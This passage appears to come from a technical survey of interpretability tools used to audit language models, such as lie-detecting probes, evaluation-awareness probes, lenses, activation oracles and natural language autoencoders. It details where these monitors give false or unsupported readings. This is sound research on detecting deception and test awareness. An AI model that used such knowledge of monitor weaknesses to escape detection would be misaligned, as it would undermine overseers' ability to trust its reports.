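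Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe, adding examples in which the instructions require a false answer. It scored 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt, and 1.000 on all three datasets of misleading cues. The 0.976 is better evidence than the perfect scores, which are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to break these particular links. Other cues probably remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue datasets but only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

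Whether such a probe is wrong depends partly on what its score is called. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say. A probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs might be detecting something real about how the model plays a character, in which case the mistake would be calling its score "truth".

Probes for evaluation awareness can have the same fault. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) fitted a probe to benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. After another model rewrote the chat messages in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. That figure fell to 7.2% when the training data varied format separately from context. Matching the texts more closely helps, but the groups still have to differ in some way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses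 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, but the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or a test. A probe fitted to them could be responding only to those words.

### Scores for cases that fit neither label

A probe for French cannot return "not applicable" for a page of chess notation, because its formula gives a probability for any activation. That probability can be very close to 0 or 1. Doubling every entry in the café activation raises the weighted sum from 2.59 to 5.18 and the probability from 0.93 to 0.994, even if no real text would produce the doubled activation. Logistic regression measures how far an activation lies from the boundary between the two groups, not whether it resembles either of them.

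In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) gave two published deception probes texts that contain falsehoods but no attempt to mislead, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and a translator's version of somebody else's deceptive line. The probes often classified these texts as deceptive. It is hard to say how the translated line should be scored, since the translator is not asserting it, but the probe has to classify it as deceptive or not. Probes can also make the opposite error. Devbunova's probes classified all 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests as "deployment".

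One remedy is to ignore a probe's output when its confidence is low. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used probes to check a decoder's claims about synthetic stories with known facts, and ignored any output with a confidence of 0.9 or less. This threshold ruled out the probes' outputs on every claim about events that the story had not yet reached, which the activation could not contain. It also ruled out 63% of their outputs on claims about earlier events, and the probes caught only 27 of 733 false claims, though they raised no false alarms. Dingeto had fitted these probes to activations from the same kind of story. An unfamiliar input such as the chess page might well get a confident score, so a confidence threshold would not necessarily filter it out.

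### Choosing the layer afterwards

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer holds the property they want, so they probe many layers and keep the best result. Suppose 80 worthless probes, one per layer, classify 100 texts split evenly between two groups. On average a probe gets 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 80 would get about 62. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real gain is smaller, but all of it comes from the researcher's choice of layer.

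*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a search of this kind. The researchers fitted probes on six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all. For each dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one test set, then tested those six probes further. Because the probes were chosen by their scores on that test set, those scores are likely too high, while fresh data would give a fair estimate. The researchers also compared their probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, which helps rule out a few easy explanations.

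Choosing the layer on data held out from training avoids this problem but can pick a poor layer. For two of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, it would have selected layers 4 and 5. They instead chose layers 22 and 36 based on performance on a separate role-play dataset, and acknowledged that this gave the two probes an advantage. One of them was the probe that fell to 0.438. Gupta and colleagues note that deception studies also differ in which tokens they read and how they combine the tokens' scores, so researchers can search over those choices for a good result too.

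### Probes that outlast their model

A probe's weights fit the model that produced its training activations. Suppose further training reverses the sign of the fourth number in every activation, and the later layers adjust to match. The model still processes French as before. But the café activation is now (1.2, −0.4, 0.7, −2.0), and the old probe, whose weights still match the old sign, gives it a weighted sum of −1.01 and a score of 0.27, down from 0.93.

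In experiments with small models, Dingeto found that probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps of model training. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted without labels to about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes in all nine cases tested, so the information had survived. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also changed shape.

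Duan found similar drift in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on narrower data, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. The median loss from fine-tuning was about 0.04 to 0.06, close to that cutoff, and the largest losses were concentrated in particular probes and layers. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But it is impossible to tell from a probe's output that the probe is stale, so someone has to check it against labelled texts after each update.

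### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder looks like a way around the problem of labels, since nobody labels the texts it learns from. In the basic design, the strength of dictionary entry $i$, usually called a feature, is

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot h + b_i)$$

which is a probe's weighted sum with negative values set to zero. The feature's name still has to come from elsewhere.

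Dictionaries can have millions of entries, so language models now write most of the names. Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 for individual neurons. They showed a language model some texts along with the neuron's activation at each token and asked it to describe the pattern. They scored the description by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activations on a text, then measuring how well the predictions matched the real activations. This procedure brings a second language model's knowledge and habits into a tool that appears to involve only arithmetic.

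The research group EleutherAI examined this kind of labelling for sparse autoencoders in 2024. Labels based only on the texts that activated a feature most strongly were too narrow, and sampling texts from the whole range of activation strengths gave better labels. The scoring, however, favoured labels that were too broad. For example, if a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still score well because its predictions are right wherever the feature is active. When a model wrote new sentences from the labels, a significant fraction of the labels failed to produce any that activated their feature.

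One feature in EleutherAI's study was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation, and the labelling model could find no pattern in the preceding text. After it was shown the words that the feature makes the target model more likely to write next, including "her", "she" and "herself", it changed its label to female pronouns. The feature's strengths were identical under both labels, but an auditor who saw only the strength and the label would have drawn quite different conclusions depending on the label.

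Even with good labels, sparse autoencoder features may not detect properties better than an ordinary probe. Saurez and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which the features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

### Lenses that turn activations into words

Lenses take their names from the target model's own vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's usual final steps to an activation from an earlier layer:

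$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. No person or second model chooses a label. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the method assumes a middle layer stores a concept in the same direction as the output layer. When this assumption is false, the lens still returns a ranked list of tokens. The lens also favors some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

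The tuned lens corrects for the difference between layers by fitting a linear map and a constant for each layer, so that the activation there predicts the model's final state. But the fitted lens tends to skip the steps in the model's reasoning and show the final answer. For example, given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model may have worked out France but not yet Paris halfway through its layers. A tuned lens that has learned which activations usually lead to Paris could already return "Paris" there. A single fitted matrix can therefore make the kind of inference that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried a verbalizer might make.

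*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian Lens to avoid this. It asks how the model's final activations would change if someone altered an earlier activation very slightly. The answer for one prompt is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers averaged these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

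$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the altered activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The lens then computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, which reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. The top-ranked words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply.

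In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, explains the advantage over the tuned lens. Regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including things the model has not yet computed. A very small change to the activation does not trigger that later computation, so its effect reflects what the activation already contains. The average effect still depends on the prompts used to calculate it, and it describes the model's general tendencies rather than what the model is doing with the activation in this text. The basic lens is also limited to concepts with a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses.

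### Why a probe's errors are easier to find

Simple tools can output information that the target model never represented. A linear probe can return a country it memorized during training, and a tuned lens can return an answer before the model has reached it. But a probe cannot produce a new kind of claim, so any outside content it adds must appear in the one number it outputs or in that number's label.

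A probe is much easier to test than an NLA explanation because it applies the same weights to every activation, so a fault found on one set of texts is likely to affect its scores on similar texts. Von Klinski and colleagues needed only three datasets to show that each of the earlier lie detectors followed a misleading cue, because each detector's score always stands for the same claim. A researcher can also refit a probe with random labels, with some people held out or with the formats swapped, and each new fit takes little computing once the activations are saved. An NLA explanation contains several claims, and the next explanation may contain different ones. An auditor who showed that the decoder was right about the café would still not know whether it had made up the travel guide. Sparse autoencoders and lenses fall in between, since their formulas are fixed but they return many numbers,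 each with a name that may need its own test.

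## How explanation decoders work and where outside content enters

Ordinary language models read tokens, so an explanation decoder needs a way to insert an activation where a token would go and a way to produce text about it. The earliest methods do this with a prompt alone, and later ones add training on up to a million examples. Training makes the descriptions more accurate, but it also gives outside content more ways to enter them, because some of the training answers come from other language models.

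### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses two model runs. In the first, the target model reads the text of interest, and the researcher saves an activation. In the second, a model, often the same one, reads an unrelated prompt containing a placeholder. The researcher replaces the internal state at the placeholder with the saved activation and lets the model continue writing. For the café text, the second prompt could be "Mozart: Austrian composer. Nile: river in Africa. X:", with the activation inserted at X, and the model might continue with "street in Paris". SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) puts the placeholder where a user's message would normally go and prompts the model to summarize that message.

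Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on models' existing but limited ability to interpret activations in unusual places. That ability is fragile. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized an NLA with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received a later layer's activation in place of a token embedding.

The prompt and the weights can both add content. If the prompt is a list of names with descriptions, the model will probably write another description, even if the activation comes from a page of chess notation. The second run is also a full run of a language model, so its later layers could add "Paris" from the street name alone. This can happen even when the same model does both runs, because it may not have retrieved the city in the first run, while reading about opening hours.

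Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle research illustrates this risk with a user's nationality. The target model's activations may contain several clues about a user without containing the conclusion that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics could combine the clues itself, and its answer would reflect the decoder's inference about the user. Unlike in the case of the memorized countries of Varn and Reck, the decoder would be adding a reasoning step that the target model didn't perform, without needing any fact that the target model lacks.

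### Training a decoder on questions and answers

LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the decoder on questions whose answers are known. Researchers give the target model a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation), for example to act like a pirate. They save activations from the system prompt or from the conversation that follows. Another language model, which can read the system prompt, writes answers to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The decoder receives the activations $h$ and the question $q$, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

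$$-\log p(a \mid q, h)$$

where $a$ is the written answer.

The model that writes the training answers sees more than the decoder does, so training penalizes the decoder for missing an answer even when the activations don't contain it. In that case, the decoder does best by giving each answer the probability with which it usually follows that question. Suppose that 60% of the training answers about tone are "formal", 30% are "playful" and 10% are "blunt". A decoder that gets nothing from the activations can reproduce those percentages, for an average loss of 1.30 bits per question, against 1.58 bits if it treated the three answers as equally likely. It learns to guess fluently instead of saying "I can't tell", which would have a much higher loss because that answer never appears in the training data.

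In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that the answers in LatentQA are often hard to retrieve from the activations, so the data may directly encourage guessing. This is their judgement of the dataset rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with what the loss rewards.

Activation oracles use the LatentQA questions along with two other kinds of data:

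| Training data | Example of a task | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts | "What is the assistant's tone?" | A language model that has read the system prompt |
| Seven classification datasets | "Is this sentiment positive?" | Existing yes-or-no labels |
| Context prediction | Write the tokens before or after the activations | The text itself |

For context prediction, Karvonen and colleagues take activations from 1 to 20 neighboring tokens and train the oracle to write the 1 to 20 tokens just before or after them. Half the texts are ordinary documents and half are conversations. This task can supply unlimited data, and no other model has to write the answers. The full training mixture has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training changes only a small set of added weights, so the oracle starts with everything the underlying chat model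 learned.

Even labels and raw text can teach an oracle to report something other than the target model's state. The label for the classification question "Is this statement true?" records whether the statement is true, so training can penalize an accurate report of the model's false belief. Training on next-token prediction has a similar problem, because, as Bauer and colleagues note, an oracle can often predict the next tokens of ordinary documents from the earlier text, with little information about the target model's state. The oracle can then learn to infer things the target model has not yet computed, as the tuned lens can.

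The way the activation goes in also matters. Karvonen and colleagues add it to the oracle's own internal state after the second layer:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation from the target model and $h_i$ is the oracle's state at placeholder $i$. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the same norm as $h_i$, so doubling an activation would not change the oracle's answer, although it can make a linear probe more confident.

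When Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength of the injected activation, their score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that a single token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, so a weak activation has trouble overriding the model's prior expectations. If that is right, the decoder invents some content because it gives too little weight to an activation it could have read.

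### What a question supplies

A question specifies the kind of answer an oracle should give, and sometimes suggests a possible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers into oracles with the LatentQA data and found that simple rewording moved the scores by about 10 points up or down. One test compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests a motive, and an oracle can answer yes without having found any motive in the activation. The two questions also ask different things, so some of the change in scores may come from one being easier than the other.

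Another oracle, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, replied that users choose the name C4YOURSELF to be "sticky" in their minds, an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such inventions harder to distinguish from accurate content than a verbalizer's, because the oracle can base a false answer on the question itself. They caution that their training recipe was minimal and used one narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

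They also argue that unprompted explanations are stronger evidence. An auditor who asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian has already suggested the answer, and the oracle could guess that it is plausible. When an NLA explanation mentions Russian, as it did with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the idea did not come from a question.

A question can also trigger a bias that has nothing to do with the activation. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits separated cases where the correct answer was "Yes" from those where it was "No" with an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle had therefore extracted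 a good deal of information from the activations that its bias toward "No" kept out of its answers.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an oracle with one generic request that did not hint at the possible answers. Language models then read either the oracle's reply or an NLA's explanation of the same activation and tried to identify the true account. They did somewhat worse with the oracle's reply, perhaps partly because oracles learn from specific questions. The two descriptions also shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could still be accurate if each covered a different part of the activation, but the concepts an auditor reads evidently depend heavily on the decoder.

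### How a natural language autoencoder is built

An NLA does not use a question, and it has a second model try to rebuild the activation from the explanation. The verbalizer always receives the same prompt, which tells it to act as an AI researcher and describe the "semantic content" of a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale the activation to a fixed length, much longer than a typical embedding, and then replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with it. The oracle method instead adds the two. They suspect that the extra length lets the activation pass nearly unchanged through the early layers to layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes the explanation, usually around 500 tokens.

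The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation $g$ at the last token. A learned affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, produces the rebuilt activation:

$$\hat{h} = Ag + c$$

Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because a model that has just read a description of a French café is in a different state from one reading about the café itself, even at the same layer. The map moves activations from one region of the space to the other.

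The two models train together to minimize the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here AV is the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and $z$ the explanation. All activations have length 1, so, as with the oracle, any information in their original length is lost. To make the loss easier to interpret, researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. This gives the fraction of variance explained:

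$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2\big]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is $1-0.24/0.80$, or 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. Neither formula includes the text that the target model read, or requires the explanation to be true or even in English, so the training procedure has to supply the English in some other way.

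### A warm start from Claude's guesses

Because plain copies of the target model write nonsense, NLA training begins with supervised examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the truncated text. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This stage, called the warm start, usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

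Claude receives the text but not the activation. The prompt instructs it to pick out the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting the next token, and to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" to bring the verbalizer closer to its eventual task. The verbalizer therefore first learns what activations mean from Claude's guesses about the model, which are based on the text alone.

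In one example, a passage about arrests in sixteenth-century Korea breaks off mid-title at "Annals of the Jos". Claude notes that the next tokens must complete the name Joseon, which is surely right. It also predicts that the account of a cabinet meeting will include direct dialogue about the fate of a man called Jo. The training procedure doesn't check whether the target model anticipated any dialogue, so the verbalizer learns to write such predictions either way.

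The prompt also suggests ten kinds of features for Claude to consider, including "Domain/genre signals". This could explain the travel guide in the café example. A verbalizer trained on many descriptions that name a genre will tend to name one for new texts, even if the target model hasn't identified one. The same tendency may affect claims about testing. One NLA explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted as a sign of evaluation awareness reads "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context". The warm start could account for the form of that statement, but it doesn't explain why the verbalizer named this genre for this text. The choice of genre may well have come from the activation.

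Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start "inevitably introduces unknown biases into the bottleneck", the text that passes between the two models. They tried to limit these biases by using mainly ordinary documents, where Claude doesn't have to guess what an AI assistant is thinking, but say they did not study this carefully. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary documents, while auditors mostly want to study conversations. The warm start can also have a lasting influence. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions kept making almost entirely implausible claims.

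### Learning from reconstruction error

After the warm start, the NLA trains on reconstruction error and no longer uses Claude's descriptions. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs a different method, because it chooses separate tokens and the error has no usable derivative with respect to those choices. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, with the reward

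$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

For each activation, training samples a group of explanations, calculates the reward for each and makes those with higher rewards more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used for open models, compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four explanations of the café activation give errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Their average is 0.30, so training makes the first two more likely and the last less likely, and does not push the third in either direction.

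In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, so each halving of the error raises the reward by the same amount. They added the logarithm to deal with a few very large errors, but these disappeared once they set all activations to the same length. Informal tests suggest that removing the logarithm would slow training but improve the writing at the same FVE.

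The reward applies to an explanation as a whole. If the best explanation mentions the café, the early hour and the travel guide, all three become more likely, even if only the first two helped the reconstructor. Over many samples, useful claims should replace useless ones, because the explanation has limited room. But a claim can help the reconstructor without being true of the text. For example, "travel guide" could help if guidebooks and café notices produce similar activations. Lek and colleagues make the more general point that the reward favors text that helps recover the activation and doesn't directly require the source to support the text's claims.

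The reward doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up. Besides the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a penalty to prevent this, which they subtract from the reward:

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{AV}_{\phi}\,\|\,\mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{init}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}_{\phi}}\left[\log\frac{\mathrm{AV}_{\phi}(z\mid h)}{\mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{init}}(z\mid h)}\right]$$

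Here $\mathrm{AV}_{\phi}$ is the verbalizer with its current weights, and $\mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the same verbalizer just after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows when the verbalizer writes text to which $\mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{init}}$ assigns low probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction.

The penalty for differing from the earlier version keeps the verbalizer's English fluent, but it also keeps the verbalizer close to everything else it learned from Claude. For example, Claude's format of short paragraphs with bold topic headings persisted throughout training. The penalty also preserves Claude's assumptions about what a language model thinks about. Training would therefore produce explanations that read like sensible accounts of a model's thoughts whether or not they were accurate, so reading that way is weak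 evidence of accuracy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation, because the rate of verifiably false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues found that the rate rose with reconstruction accuracy in three open models, so that conclusion may not hold for every NLA.

### Sampling one token at a time

A decoder draws each token with probabilities that depend on the activation and on the tokens it has already written:

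$$p(z\mid h) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},h)$$

A word drawn by chance early in an explanation can shape the rest of it. Suppose that, after "The text comes from a", a decoder gives "menu" a probability of 0.5 and "travel" a probability of 0.2. If it draws "travel", then "guide" is the natural next word, and a mention of the Latin Quarter fits well after that. The finished sentence is worded just as confidently as one that used "menu".

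Sampling several answers can expose such accidents. On the task of naming a secret word, Bauer and colleagues report that an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the 19.4% of cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were correct. Agreement helps less against errors in the decoder's weights, because a decoder that had memorized Peru as Reck's country would write "Peru" all ten times.

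### Designs that leave less room for invention

One approach, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang et al., 2025), restricts what reaches the language model by placing an encoder between the activation and the decoder. The encoder reduces the activation to a short list of concepts from a learned dictionary, much like a sparse autoencoder's, and the decoder answers questions from that list. If the list could name any 16 of 32,768 concepts, it would carry at most about 196 bits, while an activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. An auditor can also inspect the list to see which concepts the answer could have relied on. But a decoder that receives a concept for rue Mouffetard can still add "Paris" from its training. The concepts also need names, which brings back the problems of labelling sparse autoencoder features.

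Other designs restrict the output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases instead of generating free text. It turns each phrase into a direction in the activation space, using only the phrase itself, and compares that direction with the activation. It cannot add a travel guide unless "travel guide" is among the candidates. However, the candidates come partly from the source text, so a high-scoring phrase may reflect how the researchers drew up the list. To check this, they keep the list fixed and swap in an activation from elsewhere. The ranking should change if it reflects the activation. StateWitness, a tool for detecting deception, restricts the output further by scoring only the margin between two forced choices. This leaves almost no room for elaboration, but both possible answers come from the question.

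Better training data can reduce the incentive to guess. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, into two parts. Sonnet then wrote a question about the second part that was meant to be answerable from the first part's activations but, to discourage text inversion, hard to answer from its words. Replacing LatentQA with this dataset raised the score on their benchmark, where chance is 0, from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain among changes that together brought the score to 0.435.

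The resulting oracles gave more specific answers, but Bauer and colleagues say they still hallucinate often. Another model still decides what the activations could plausibly reveal. The answers also come from reasoning that the target model had not yet written, so the oracle might learn how such reasoning usually continues without reading the target model's plan.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs), Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward from a language model that checks claims against the text, rewarding those that are verifiably true and penalizing those that are verifiably false. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Using it only for a final 50 iterations made the claims more accurate and caused little other harm, except that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected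 into the activations. The checker could easily count a correct report of an injected concept as false because the concept isn't in the text. For the same reason, the reward might discourage reports of unspoken suspicions, which auditors most want to find.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. They show that the usual reward can give no credit for true but partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and an explanation narrows it to left or right. The average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best expected error is the same as with no explanation. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, which is easier once up and down are ruled out. On three models, this kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of confabulation.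 They note that Flow-NLA could still reward unsupported wording, because the target is still the activation, not the truth of the text.

Some improvements give the decoder more activations. Bazzani and Mossing give their verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a weighted combination of those at earlier positions. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions an oracle received, probably because the relevant information is often spread over many tokens. But a decoder with activations from a whole conversation can combine clues that the target model never put together, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped to prevent by using a single activation.

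## Whose knowledge an explanation reports

When a decoder writes "Paris" for the café text, the city may come from the target model's activation or from knowledge stored in the decoder's own weights. Because of this ambiguity, Li and colleagues tested whether decoders convey privileged information, which no one can get from a model's inputs and outputs. A decoder that only restates the input conveys none, because the auditor already has the input.

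### A benchmark that needs no activation

Li and colleagues started with a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that decoders succeed. The target model reads a text about some subject, such as the United States, and the decoder has to supply a related fact, such as the currency. The benchmark covers six kinds of fact, including the sports athletes play and the constellations stars belong to. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in its first 20 tokens.

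With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and decoder, Patchscopes averaged 0.38 and a decoder trained on LatentQA averaged 0.64. A plain copy of the same model, given the input text and the question but no activation, also averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B in both roles, this text-only baseline averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA decoder and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The decoder must have used the activation, since it had no other way of learning that the question was about the United States, but these results show that it needed nothing else from the target. It could have read "United States" from the activation and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. Because the target and the decoder were versions of the same model, both would nearly always give the same currency, so the benchmark cannot show which one's knowledge the answer came from. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the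 input from the activations and found that a model could often answer about as well from the reconstruction, so a decoder could work this way in practice.

The LatentQA decoder beat the baseline on some kinds of question, such as athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76), and did worse on others, such as the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). The gains might come from extra information in the activations, or from LatentQA training, which teaches the decoder to give short answers that fit within 20 tokens.

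### Facts about people who do not exist

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on made-up biographies and interviews of invented people, which the decoders never saw. Each person has a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. In the basic version of the dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a Brazilian-sounding name is probably Brazilian. A shuffled version reassigns the attributes so that they no longer fit the names, and a fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes.

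| Dataset | Question | Text only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Basic | Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Country | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled | Board game | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Fantasy | Country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy | Board game | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LatentQA decoder scored 0.72 for countries, but it was evidently guessing from the names. The text-only model, which had never seen the biographies either, scored 0.36 from the names alone. When the facts were shuffled so that names no longer helped, the decoder's score fell to 0.03, although the target had trained on the shuffled facts in the same way. Li and colleagues also found that the decoder's answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

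They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the decoder had learned the fantasy facts, much as in the earlier example of Reck and Peru. The target, plain Llama, had no information about these people, so a faithful decoder would have scored 0. The LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50.

The decoder stated the fantasy facts about as often when the target model had not learned them as when it had. In the experiment where both models had learned the facts, the average over the six attributes was 0.24 for LatentQA and 0.35 for Patchscopes. In the experiment where only the decoder had learned them, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37.

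Lucky guesses probably account for some of these scores. The reversed experiment used at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so a decoder that had learned the list and picked from it at random would be right at least 10% of the time. That could explain most of the 0.12 for countries, but hardly the 0.45 for foods. Even these guesses would rely on information that only the decoder could have supplied, because the target had never encountered the list.

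Patchscopes also had the advantage of many attempts at each question. Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of inserting the activation at each of the decoder's layers in turn and giving credit if any output contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so if each output independently had a 1% chance of naming the right board game, at least one would be right 27.5% of the time ($1-0.99^{32}=0.275$). Patchscopes scored 0.27 on shuffled board games, and Li and colleagues suspect that this score is due to chance.

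The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because the decoders may have failed to read the facts or the facts may have been missing from the activations. A model probably doesn't need to retrieve a person's favorite board game when it processes their name. Linear probes that Li and colleagues fitted to activations about the fantasy people averaged only 0.25. The answers were also made-up words, which a decoder might be unable to produce even if the activations encoded them.

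These results come from 8-billion-parameter models and mostly from short factual questions. Li and colleagues list both as limitations and leave open whether larger decoders would be more faithful. The decoders also had less varied training than the activation oracles that came soon afterwards.

### Facts that the target learned later

Karvonen and colleagues obtained the strongest evidence on the other side. They trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then applied it to copies of that model that had been trained further. The oracle's weights could not contain the facts that the copies learned in this further training. If the oracle answers questions about those facts more accurately than it could from the input text and guessing, the extra accuracy must have come through the activations.

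Let $K$ again stand for whether the target has learned a fact. If the decoder's weights, the question and the text are all independent of $K$, the explanation $Z$ can depend on $K$ only through the activation $H$. The data processing inequality then gives $I(K;Z)\le I(K;H)$, so if the explanation varies with $K$, the activation carried information about whether the target had learned the fact.

They rebuilt the shuffled PersonaQA dataset with 100 people and gave the target model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. On the open models, an untrained decoder answered about 5% of open-ended questions correctly, and a decoder trained on the full mixture answered about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the trained decoder reached 35%. Often only three to five of the 100 people share an answer, so repeating one such answer for everyone would be correct 3% to 5% of the time. The untrained decoder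 was therefore close to guessing, and the trained ones did clearly better than that.

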